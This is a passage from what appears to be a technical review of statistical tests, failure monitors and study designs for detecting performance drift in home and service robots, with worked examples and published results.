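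ADWIN's formula assumes that results are independent and lie between 0 and 1, but nothing else about their distribution, so it needs a large difference or many episodes to detect a change. With 140 episodes in each part and δ = 0.05, the averages have to differ by 27 percentage points. Detecting a fall of ten points takes about 1,200 episodes on each side, or about 840 with a refinement that uses the measured variance. That is more than five months of the home robot's operation after the change. ADWIN is better suited to sensor readings that arrive many times a second, but those are strongly correlated, which violates the assumption of independence. Dropping old data also makes the robot's worse performance the new standard, so the maker should store data from the original reference period separately.

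The kernel two-sample test, which Gretton and colleagues described in 2012, compares whole distributions rather than averages. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two readings are, such as exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)). If x and x′ come from the reference data and y and y′ from recent data, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

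The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) compares the similarity within each set of measurements with the similarity between the sets, and is zero if the distributions are the same. For the earlier fall in approach speed from 0.20 to 0.17 metres per second, with the kernel width σ equal to the standard deviation of 0.02, MMD² is about 0.36. As in Cobb and Van Looveren's method, the set labels are shuffled to test whether a measured value is unusually large.

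MMD can compare images or internal features as well as speeds, and nobody has to specify the kind of change beforehand. The shuffling assumes that readings are interchangeable if nothing has changed, which fails if readings from the same day resemble each other more than readings from different days. The result also depends on σ. A very large σ hides small differences, and a very small one makes all readings look equally unlike each other. The standard test is designed to be run once, so running it every evening raises the chance of a false alarm, as described above.

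### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Some newer tests let an engineer check the evidence after every episode and stop whenever it seems strong enough. They measure the evidence as the money held by a bettor who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are set so that the bettor can't expect to profit if the claim is true. Formally, the bettor's money is an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value under that claim is at most 1 at any stopping time. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the engineer checks.

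An e-detector turns such bets into a test for a change at an unknown time. One version starts a new bet at every episode and adds up their values. Its recursive form is

Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0,

where Lₙ multiplies the stake of every open bet after episode n. For the home robot, L is 2 after a failure and 8/9 after a success, the same likelihood ratios as in CUSUM but without the logarithm. If nothing has changed, the expected value of M when someone stops is at most the expected number of episodes. An alarm at 1,000 therefore cannot come, on average, before 1,000 episodes.

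*Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, describes e-detectors as a general framework built on the CUSUM procedure. *E-detectors* treats CUSUM as a version that keeps only the most successful bet. Because a sum of bets is at least as large as its largest part, the summed version never raises the alarm later than CUSUM with the same threshold, and it has the same guarantee. Shin and colleagues recommend the summed version when the maker cannot calculate a tighter threshold.

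The guarantee holds even when episodes depend on one another. The version for yes-or-no outcomes requires only that, before the change, the chance of failure given everything that has happened so far never exceeds a fixed limit. Shin and colleagues applied this to eight seasons of wins and losses by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose games vary with form and injuries. They assumed a chance of winning of at most 49% before the change and looked for a rise to at least 51%. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. With point differences instead of wins, the summed version raised its alarm in March 2015 and CUSUM in February 2016.

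This is a closer match to one owner's handovers than a simulated pendulum, but the limit must hold in every context. If the owner's last request of the day always comes after dark, when the robot fails 30% of the time, a limit of 10% is wrong even though the average failure rate is 10%. Raising the limit to 30% would make the detector useless in daylight, so the maker needs a separate limit for each context. The bounds on detection delay assume independent, identically distributed episodes after the change, so the calculated delay of a month is only a guide.

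An average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so it can be used to cover changes of unknown size. Suppose the maker averages three, tuned to failure rates of 15%, 20% and 40%. The average reaches the threshold of 1,000 by the time any one of them reaches 3,000. By the simple division used earlier, a rise to 20% then takes about 180 episodes to detect instead of 156, and a rise to 40% takes about 26.

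### Harmful and harmless change

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change does harm. Their test has a tolerance, ε, and raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that

R_now > R_reference + ε,

where R is the expected loss, such as the failure rate. It computes an upper confidence limit for the reference rate and a lower limit for the current one that stays valid under continuous checking. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than ε. The probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is then at most a chosen δ, a much stricter promise than a long average run length.

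In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Shifting the digits was the only tested distortion that consistently did serious harm to the network's accuracy, even though it looks harmless to a person. In another experiment, which used photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A test that responded to any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all of these distortions.

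The strict guarantee requires more reference data than a single home robot can easily collect. With 14 failures in 140 reference episodes, the 97.5% upper limit for the failure rate is about 16%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the current rate must be demonstrably above 21% to trigger an alarm. A robot that now fails 20% of the time would probably never trigger one, however long it ran. With 1,000 reference episodes and the same 10% failure rate, the upper limit falls to 12% and the alarm threshold to 17%, which this robot would exceed, but collecting that many episodes takes 200 days.

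The test also averages the failure rate over all episodes since monitoring began. If the robot fails 10% of the time for 300 episodes and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 300 episodes to reach 15%. Starting a new test at every episode, as e-detectors do, removes this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shift as a change that happens at an unknown time, and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

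All these tests need true outcomes, although Podkopaev and Ramdas allow them to arrive late or for only some episodes. *Prediction-powered* methods reduce the human labelling needed by combining a few human labels with many machine labels, and use the human ones to correct the machine's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops this approach for deployed models while still controlling false alarms. The maker could apply it using the 20 clips that somebody labels by hand each week. The correction works only if those clips are representative, and they will not be if the owner switches the camera off on bad days.

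### Watching inputs or outcomes

Tests on inputs, such as camera images, can give early warning without labels, but they also respond to harmless changes such as new wallpaper. They can also miss harmful changes, such as smooth gripper pads, which cause failures without changing the images before the grasp. A test on outcomes ignores the wallpaper and detects the failures caused by the pads, but it is slower, and an owner who helps the robot can hide the decline.

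If the robot's approach speed falls from 0.20 to 0.17 metres per second, a CUSUM tuned to that change gains about 1.1 per episode and reaches 6.9 after six episodes, compared with 156 episodes for the fall in success. Nobody knows by the sixth episode whether the slower approach matters, and the owner may even prefer it.

*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops a CUSUM test for groups of robots that move together. The robots' positions and speeds vary mainly in a few shared directions, which change when the group splits or merges with another. The method estimates these directions from a window of later readings and scores how strongly the current reading follows them. Using later readings keeps the estimate independent of the reading being scored, but delays each score by the length of the window.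 The researchers evaluated the method on simulated data and data on swarm behaviour. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed readings with a known noise level, and the swarms did not include people, so the results support using the method for groups of robots more than for a single robot working with people.

For the home robot, an alarm from images or movements can start extra probe tasks overnight, which don't inconvenience the owner if the alarm is false, while an alarm from outcomes justifies a visit. Monitors that can stop a single episode as it fails need a different kind of threshold, such as a conformal one, because they have seconds rather than weeks to respond.

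CUSUM works best on the probe tasks, because their attempts are closer to independent. In the earlier example, worn pads reduced probe success from 58 in 60 to 47 in 60. A CUSUM tuned to that fall, with the threshold of 6.9, would detect it after about 29 attempts, or ten days at 20 a week. It would not detect the owner's injured shoulder, so the test on real handovers also has to keep running.

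## Failure monitors for single episodes, and how they go out of date

At five episodes a day, the CUSUM test on outcomes takes about a month to detect that the home robot now fails 20% of the time, and by then it has failed about 30 times. A failure monitor checks the robot during each episode and raises an alarm if the attempt looks likely to fail, so that the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

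### From alarms to a drift signal

A monitor computes a score each time the policy plans its next actions, and raises the alarm once the score exceeds a threshold. Over weeks, the share of episodes with an alarm can also indicate drift. Let f be the robot's failure rate, t the share of failures the monitor catches, and u the share of successful episodes in which it raises a false alarm. The alarm rate is

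m = tf + u(1 − f),

which has the same form as the earlier formula for an imperfect engagement estimator. With f = 10%, t = 80% and u = 10%, the home robot's monitor raises an alarm in 17% of episodes, or about six a week. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm rate rises to 24%, or about eight a week. That is a rise of roughly one standard deviation, compared with two for the weekly number of failures. Alarms are therefore a weaker signal than outcomes, but nobody has to judge how each episode ended.

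The signal is useful only while t and u stay the same. If the share of failures the monitor catches falls from 80% to 50%, the alarm rate at the doubled failure rate is 18%, and the robot's decline is hard to detect.

### AUROC

Researchers usually report a monitor's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful episodes wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

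Suppose two failing episodes have peak scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three successful ones have 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The failing episode scores higher in five of the six pairs of one failing and one successful episode, so the AUROC is 0.83. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change the AUROC, but it would create a false alarm if the threshold were 0.7. A monitor can therefore go out of date because it ranks episodes badly or because its threshold no longer suits its scores. Moving the threshold can correct only the second problem.

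AUROC can also overstate how well a monitor works. In simulation, failed attempts often continue until time runs out, so elapsed time alone can identify them. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, calculated that a monitor using only elapsed time would catch every failure in one set of simulated tasks, with false alarms in about 10% of successes. They therefore compare scores only up to the length of each task's shortest episode, which reduces the AUROC for elapsed time to 0.5.

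On a real robot, an operator usually stops a failing attempt early, which leaves fewer frames in which a monitor can detect the failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that 64% to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed simulated attempts came after the failure had begun, compared with 9% to 14% on a real robot. The monitors tested in the paper reached an AUROC of 1.00 on one simulated suite, but the best one on the real robot reached 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts.

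### Plans that contradict each other

Sentinel, a monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), runs two detectors in parallel. One, called STAC, detects erratic behaviour. The robot carries out only the first part of each action chunk before planning the next, so successive chunks overlap. STAC samples a batch of possible chunks each time and measures the statistical distance between successive distributions over the overlapping steps. If the home robot plans to pass the table on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the distance is large.

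A robot that pushes steadily against a closed cupboard has consistent plans, so Sentinel's other detector is a vision-language model that judges from camera images whether the task is progressing. Sentinel needs no examples of failure. Agia's dissertation covers the same system, with tests that included closing a box in simulation and tucking in a real chair.

Later comparisons have tested the two ideas separately, with mixed results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, for which chance is 0.5. On ten long simulated tasks with the policy π0, STAC scored 0.62 on tasks used to develop the monitors and 0.49 on new ones. But a similar consistency score did well in simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76 on two suites. The policies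 and tasks differed, so consistency may be a good signal only for some policies.

Vision-language judges are slow. The one Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds per check, long enough for the home robot to drop the glass, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Their own monitor took a thousandth of a second and reached 0.84.

### Scores learned from a policy's features

*SAFE* (2025) starts from the finding that a VLA's internal features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. It trains a small network on recorded successful and failed episodes to estimate the likelihood of failure from these features.

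SAFE's training labels are crude because they mark every moment of a failed episode as a failure. If the home robot carries a glass across the room perfectly and then drops it, most of those moments were normal. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this blurs when a failure begins. They create approximate labels for each moment by looking for signs of failure in the planned actions, such as a frozen arm or contradictory plans, and ask people to label only the episodes about which the detector is most uncertain.

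Hide-and-Seek, the monitor by Park and colleagues, needs only the outcome of each episode as a training label. Training pushes the highest score in a failed episode above the highest in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed episode's score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.97 on familiar tasks with cubes and 0.91 on new ones. A version of SAFE scored 0.99 and 0.80 on the same tasks.

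These scores are averages over three thresholds, with target false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% of successful episodes. At 20%, the home robot would raise about six false alarms in a normal week. The researchers' tasks did not involve a person, but an owner who had to respond to that many false alarms might well start ignoring them.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train only on successful episodes. They label each moment with the share of the episode that remains, 1 − t/T, where T is the episode's length, and fit a linear function that estimates this share from the policy's features. The monitor's score is the estimate minus the share that would normally remain at that time:

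s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ),

where ζ̂ is the estimate and μ the average length of a successful episode. Suppose a handover normally takes 30 seconds. After 20 seconds, a third of it should remain. If the probe estimates 60%, the score is 0.27 and the robot is well behind schedule.

This score doesn't distinguish delays caused by the robot from delays caused by the person. For example, an owner who finishes reading a paragraph before taking the glass puts the episode behind schedule. If the owner gradually becomes slower, the alarm rate could rise for weeks without any fault in the robot.

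### Unfamiliar scenes

Novelty scores measure how far the current images or features are from those in successful episodes. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the difference in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. Training requires no examples of failure. But like other tests on inputs, these scores respond to harmless changes, and *EqC* (2026) points out that they can then prompt unnecessary and disruptive takeovers.

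*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduced FIPER, which predicts failure when a run of observations is unfamiliar and the policy's possible next actions vary widely. The paper's experiments covered only policies trained for a single task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared most of these signals on the same episodes, all with π0.5. They tested FIPER's two parts separately, along with a version of FAIL-Detect, another published monitor, that measures novelty in the policy's features. The table gives AUROCs. In simulation, these measure how well a signal separates failed episodes from successful ones (600 episodes, half of them failures). On the real arm, they measure how well it separates moments before a failure began from moments after, in 120 episodes.

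| Monitor | Signal | Simulation, all tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Consistency of plans | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| FIPER, actions | Uncertainty about actions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| FIPER, observations | Novelty of images | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| FAIL-Detect | Novelty of features | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Features, with failures in training | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
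| Progress Probes | Features, successes only | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Novelty is a good sign of failure until the task changes, since a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds. The features that SAFE and Progress Probes use carry over better to new tasks in simulation, but SAFE's advantage disappears on the real arm.

The figures for the real arm come from only 20 episodes per task and vary a lot. For pouring coffee beans, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it did not. It is hard to see why training on a task would make a monitor so much worse at it, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

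Even good monitors may detect failures late. When its threshold was set to give false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, the progress probe had detected 19% of simulated failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

### Conformal prediction

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns a record of past scores into a limit on false alarms. In its simplest form, the maker collects n successful episodes that the monitor has not trained on and sorts their peak scores. The threshold is the score at position

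⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the lowest, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successes and α = 10%, this is the 18th score. If the next successful episode resembles the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places exceed the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. The method needs at least nine successes for this α. The home robot's four-week reference period provides 126.

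Most of the monitors above use a threshold that varies over the episode. Scores may rise naturally as the gripper approaches a glass, for example, and a fixed threshold would have to be high enough to allow for that rise throughout the episode.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that assigned random scores could satisfy it and still miss most failures. The guarantee also requires the new and old episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. In a home, the deployment distribution normally changes and data are normally dependent over time, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not automatically hold under either condition.

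In the earlier example, the home robot succeeds at 95% of requests in daylight and 70% after dark. Suppose its monitor raises false alarms in 5% of daylight successes and 30% of successes after dark. In summer, with 80% of requests in daylight, the overall false-alarm rate is about 9%. In winter, with half the requests after dark, it is about 16%. Neither the robot nor the monitor has changed, but the threshold no longer gives the false-alarm rate the maker intended. In their simulations, Jadhav and colleagues tested SAFE with a fixed threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate and found rates between 8% and 23%.

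### Preparing for shift in advance

If the maker knows roughly what will change, it can include those changes in the monitor's data from the start. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE in *SAFECAST*. They added distracting objects to a scene or reworded the instruction without changing the task, ran the policy again, and used the new episodes to train the monitor and set its threshold. On a real arm, they also varied backgrounds and introduced new objects.

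Their summary measure rose in all four comparisons, for example from 0.55 to 0.67 for one policy on the real arm and from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation. They call it ROC-AUC, but they calculate it from a limited range of thresholds, and a monitor that always raises the alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. These figures therefore can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

The results look worse on F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. For π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but raising the alarm in every episode would have scored 0.73. Constant alarms score that well because most of those episodes failed. With a robot that fails 10% of the time, they would score only 0.18. The experiment shows that deliberately varied data improved SAFE, but not that the improved monitor would be useful on a fairly reliable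 robot.

Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift, and that changes outside the prepared set may still degrade detection. A maker can easily prepare for dim light and vague requests, but it is much harder to prepare for an owner who, in week six, starts grabbing the glass early.

### When the policy improves

A fixed monitor can also miss a larger share of failures as the policy improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same vision-language model to judge success throughout a policy's training. The policy's average success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Before training, the model wrongly accepted 31.1% of "hovers", one kind of failure. After training, it wrongly accepted 50.0% of those that remained, because training had removed more of the failures that were easy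 to recognise.

Wrongly accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, so the robot's owner would be better off. But a maker who used the judge to count the remaining failures would miss a larger share of them than before. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

### Streaming Failure Forecasting

Jadhav and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), starts with a small network trained on early episodes to predict failure from a VLA's features. Everything in this network then stays fixed except the last layer, a list of 130 weights θ that turns the network's output z into a score, θᵀz. After each episode, SFF chooses the weights that minimise

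Σₖ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ (1/nₖ) Σ (yₖ − θᵀz)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖².

The outer sum runs over all episodes k up to the current one, e, and the inner sum over the nₖ policy calls in each. The outcome yₖ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Dividing by nₖ stops long episodes from dominating. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values θ̄, so the monitor changes little until it has seen enough outcomes. (The full formula also includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights.)

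The factor ρ gives older episodes less weight, but at the researchers' value of 0.999, an episode from eight weeks ago would still have 76% of its original weight in the home robot's monitor. SFF therefore adapts mainly by accumulating evidence. It does not store past episodes, and an update takes a few milliseconds on a small computer.

The threshold τ follows a separate rule. It changes only after a successful episode, because only then can an alarm have been false:

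τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the episode raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten raises an alarm. When the researchers updated the threshold after failures as well, correct alarms also pushed it up. In one simulated suite, the monitor then flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

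### Tests in simulation

The simulations used one VLA, SmolVLA. After 200 ordinary episodes, the researchers changed the conditions every 60 episodes without warning by dimming the light, recolouring objects, moving the camera or imitating wear. They designed SFF on one suite of tasks, fixed its settings, and tested it once on five others.

The table gives the AUROC within each task for episodes 21 to 60 after a change. The frozen monitor never changes. The resetting monitor retrains on recent episodes whenever an MMD-based test detects drift.

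| Suite | Frozen | Reset on detected drift | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Spatial, researchers' own policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| Spatial, used for design | 0.705 | 0.654 | 0.750 |

In every suite, a monitor that was reset when drift was detected ranked failures worse than one that was left alone. These results suggest that discarding the old monitor and training a new one, which may be an engineer's natural response to a drift alarm, can do harm.

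Late detection explains only part of why the resetting monitor scored below the frozen one. On the design suite, the drift test fired a median of 17 episodes after the change. But even a monitor that reset at exactly the right moment scored below the frozen one on both suites where the researchers tried it (0.691 against 0.705, and 0.684 against 0.719). A reset replaces hundreds of episodes that are still informative about failure with a few dozen new ones. For example, if dim light makes the home robot miss a glass, the miss probably still looks much like one in daylight.

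SFF outperformed the frozen monitor by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of the five test suites, but it made no clear difference with the researchers' own fine-tuned policy. A novelty score was also competitive, reaching 0.805 on LIBERO-Goal. In later checks, the consistency of action chunks, which needs no outcome labels, ranked failures better than SFF on several suites.

The success-only rule had a false alarm rate of 8% to 9% overall, but 19% to 37% when the light and the objects changed together.

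### Tests on recorded real robots

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small real arms. People had labelled each run a success or a failure. The researchers fed the recorded observations back through the original policies to recover the internal features, then ran the monitor on the runs in sequence. Each sequence started with 15 runs for training and calibration and later switched to another task or policy version without warning.

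On the original task, the frozen monitor had an average AUROC of 0.62. After the switch, it fell to 0.536, close to chance. The figures below are averaged across the four VLAs and all runs after the switch.

| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Full reset at the true switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| SFF | 0.656 |

SFF beat the frozen monitor for every VLA. Resetting helped here, unlike in simulation, probably because the old monitor had only a few training runs and the change was much larger. A full reset at the true switch is also the more realistic comparison, since a maker normally knows when it releases a new version. SFF beat the full reset by 0.044, but the researchers planned that comparison only after seeing the main results.

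An AUROC of 0.656 means that the monitor scores the failing run higher in about two out of three pairs of one failing and one successful run, which is still not very good. That figure is an average, and SFF took time to improve after a switch. SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. At five episodes a day, the home robot would reach its 21st episode on the fifth day after a change.

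Learning also made the monitor perform worse when nothing had changed. Before the switch, SFF averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for a version of SAFE. A monitor might therefore do better with its weights frozen if its maker could be sure that the home was stable.

The 40 switches are ordered pairs drawn from only 14 fine-tuned policies, so they are less varied than 40 independent switches would be. In 38 of them, the task changed along with the policy's parameters. The other two changed only the policy version, as an ordinary update to the home robot would. None of the real tests involved slow wear, a gradual change in lighting, or a person getting used to the robot. The researchers have not yet run SFF live.

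### How long the bound takes to help in a home

The threshold rule guarantees that, after N successful episodes, the share that raised a false alarm is within (1 + η)/(ηN) of α, or 21/N when η = 0.05. This doesn't require the episodes to be exchangeable, and it holds for any scores between 0 and 1, even while the monitor is still learning.

The home robot succeeds in about 4.5 of its five daily episodes, so N grows slowly:

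| Time in use | Successes | Guaranteed range of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 32 | 0% to 76% |
| 4 weeks | 126 | 0% to 27% |
| 8 weeks | 252 | 2% to 18% |
| 26 weeks | 819 | 7% to 13% |
| 52 weeks | 1,638 | 9% to 11% |

The bound is nearly useless for the first month. It comes within five percentage points of the target only after 420 successes, or about 13 weeks. If the robot gets worse, it succeeds less often, so the bound tightens more slowly. The actual false-alarm rate may be close to 10% much sooner, as it was in simulation, but this isn't guaranteed.

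A larger step of η = 0.1 would lower the bound to 11/N, or about four percentage points after eight weeks. But each false alarm would then raise the threshold by 0.09, and two in a row could make the monitor miss the next real failure.

The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole period since the start. Suppose false alarms occur in 4% of successes for six weeks and 30% for the next two. The average over the eight weeks is 10.5%, well within the bound, even though the owner has just had two weeks of frequent interruptions.

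Pooling data from 100 homes would provide 420 successes within a day, but a shared threshold would guarantee only the fleet's average false-alarm rate, which can again hide one badly affected home.

### Outcome labels from a person

SFF requires a label for how each episode ended. Jadhav and colleagues tested the effect of wrong and missing labels by altering the recorded outcomes. Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real runs. Removing half of them made little difference in simulation but lowered the AUROC by 0.060 on the real runs, which had far fewer labels to begin with.

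They altered the labels at random, but a person's influence on the outcome is systematic. Suppose the owner notices that the gripper is slipping and takes the glass early. If the maker counts this as a success, the monitor learns that a slipping grip is harmless. If the monitor had raised an alarm, the threshold also goes up by 0.045, so a correct warning makes the next one less likely. An owner who regularly steps in could gradually train the monitor to miss the problem they are correcting. Counting every takeover as a failure prevents this, provided the log records the takeover.

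Alarms can also remove labels, because if the robot stops whenever the monitor raises an alarm, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. In simulated replays where half the alarms stopped the robot, the AUROC changed by between −0.019 and +0.006, so the missing outcomes had little effect. In a home, the owner might respond to frequent stops by no longer asking for difficult things, and a replay cannot reproduce that.

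### Reading the alarm rate of a monitor that learns

An adaptive threshold makes the alarm rate less useful for detecting drift, because the rule moves the false alarm rate back toward 10% after every change. Suppose worn pads make successful handovers shakier, so that 25% of them raise an alarm. At first the threshold rises by 0.0075 per success on average, or by up to about 0.24 in a week. False alarms become rarer as it rises, and within a few weeks the alarm rate may be close to what it was before the pads wore down.

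The maker should therefore record the threshold as well as the alarms, since a steady rise in the threshold is a sign of drift. It can also run a frozen copy of the monitor in the background, with its original threshold, and apply a CUSUM test to that copy's alarms. The copy never interrupts the owner, so its false alarms do little harm. The copy is a fair reference only until the next policy update, because features from two versions of a policy are hard to compare. After an update, the maker needs probe tasks and real outcomes until the new version has its own reference period.

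## Study designs that reveal drift over weeks

A reference period or a frozen copy of a monitor helps only if the maker plans for it before the robot arrives. Many home robot tests are too short to need either.

### Many homes, one visit each

In September 2026, the robotics company Figure published a test of its humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. Figure had trained the robot's policy, Helix 2.5, first on recordings of people's everyday behaviour and then on task data collected elsewhere. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, using one fixed version of the policy per task in all the homes. Figure set the grading criteria beforehand and gave no partial credit. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking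 at most a minute per toy. An attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

Alexander Levi's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A comparison policy without the training on human behaviour completed 8.3% according to Levi and 9% according to Infobae. Gulf News notes that these results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure does not consider general humanoid robotics solved.

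A study of drift could use the same rules, since a frozen policy and a strict definition of success make results from different dates comparable. But Figure tested the robot in each home on only one date. The company had rented the homes, as its chief executive wrote on X (Adcock, 2026), so nobody there had weeks of experience with the robot. The test shows how well the policy works in a new home, but gives little evidence of how well it works in the same home after weeks of use.

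Figure could turn this into a drift study by testing the same policy in the same homes again two months later. If attempts are independent, about 390 in each round would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 46%. This would cover changes in the robot and the rooms, but it still wouldn't cover changes in a person who lives with the robot.

### Changing the policy and changing it back

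In a reversal design, researchers replace one policy with another and later restore the original. *Learning on the Job* used this design at a museum in Lincoln, England. From 2019 until the COVID lockdown, the robot there had visited the exhibits in the same order on every tour and asked visitors whether they wanted more detail. An earlier analysis had found that visitors completed only about 18% of tours.

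For eight weeks from December 2021, a learning policy chose the order of the exhibits and when to add detail, updating its estimates after every tour. The fixed tour then returned for two weeks. In the learning weeks, exhibits per tour rose by 22.8%, as described earlier, and the completion rate was over 30% higher than with the fixed tour. Both figures fell back when the fixed tour returned.

The same fixed-tour policy ran before the lockdown and again in 2022, after the learning weeks, so comparing the two periods also gives a rough check on whether the surroundings had changed. Visitors stayed for about as many exhibits in both periods, so there is no sign that museum visitors in general had become more patient.

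The robot earned a positive reward for every action, and a larger one if visitors seemed engaged, so longer tours tended to earn more. Because the reward favored prolonging tours, the longer tours do not by themselves show that visitors enjoyed them more.

Detected engagement rose after the fixed tour returned, but this doesn't show whether face masks or less interested visitors had lowered it in the learning weeks. The rise is evidence against masks as the cause only if visitors kept wearing them. The paper doesn't report mask wearing by period, and England dropped its legal requirement to wear masks in indoor public places in late January 2022, shortly before the fixed tour returned.

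Switching policies every week would have helped separate these explanations, because both policies would have run while masks were common. Suppose researchers choose four of eight weeks at random for the learned policy and use the fixed one in the others. There are 70 ways to choose the weeks, so if the policies were equivalent, the chance that the learned policy's four weeks would be the best four is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Researchers can't calculate this chance if they run each policy in a single block and choose the order themselves.

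Reversal suits a museum because most visitors are new, although the study did not track returning visitors. In a home, the owner will have adapted to the other version, so the maker should exclude the first few days after each switch from the analysis. Switching back cannot undo a lasting change in the owner, such as no longer asking for difficult things.

### Two groups over the same weeks

Running two policies at the same time, with different people, avoids mistaking the effects of the season for those of a policy change. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, placed a small humanoid robot in each of two British classrooms for nine school days. The 59 children, aged seven and eight, took turns sorting pictures on a touchscreen with their classroom's robot. They completed 199 five-minute sessions, or three to four per child.

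One robot used the children's names, matched its speed and accuracy to theirs, and repeated material they found hard, while the other behaved the same way with everyone. The researchers wrote the main adaptation rules themselves, so the study is more useful as an example of a design than as evidence about learned policies.

On a test about the Stone Age, the average score rose from 73% to 81% in the class with the adaptive robot and from 76% to 80% in the other. Baxter and colleagues based their comparison on the normalised gain,

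g = (after − before) / (maximum − before),

which averaged 0.25 with the adaptive robot and −0.38 with the fixed one. This measure can exaggerate small slips by good pupils. A child who goes from 12 to 18 out of 24 has a gain of 0.5, but one who goes from 23 to 21 has a gain of −2. A few such children can make a class's average negative even when most of the class has improved. Five of the 29 children in the fixed robot's class also had no result on the second test, while all 30 in the other class did.

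A more serious problem is that each robot was used with only one class, so the study cannot distinguish an effect of the robot from an effect of the class. Spelling scores rose from 62% to 80% in the adaptive robot's class and fell from 65% to 53% in the other, although neither robot taught spelling. Baxter and colleagues tentatively suggest that the adaptive robot had a wider benefit, but the classes may have had different teaching in those weeks, which could also have affected the Stone Age results.

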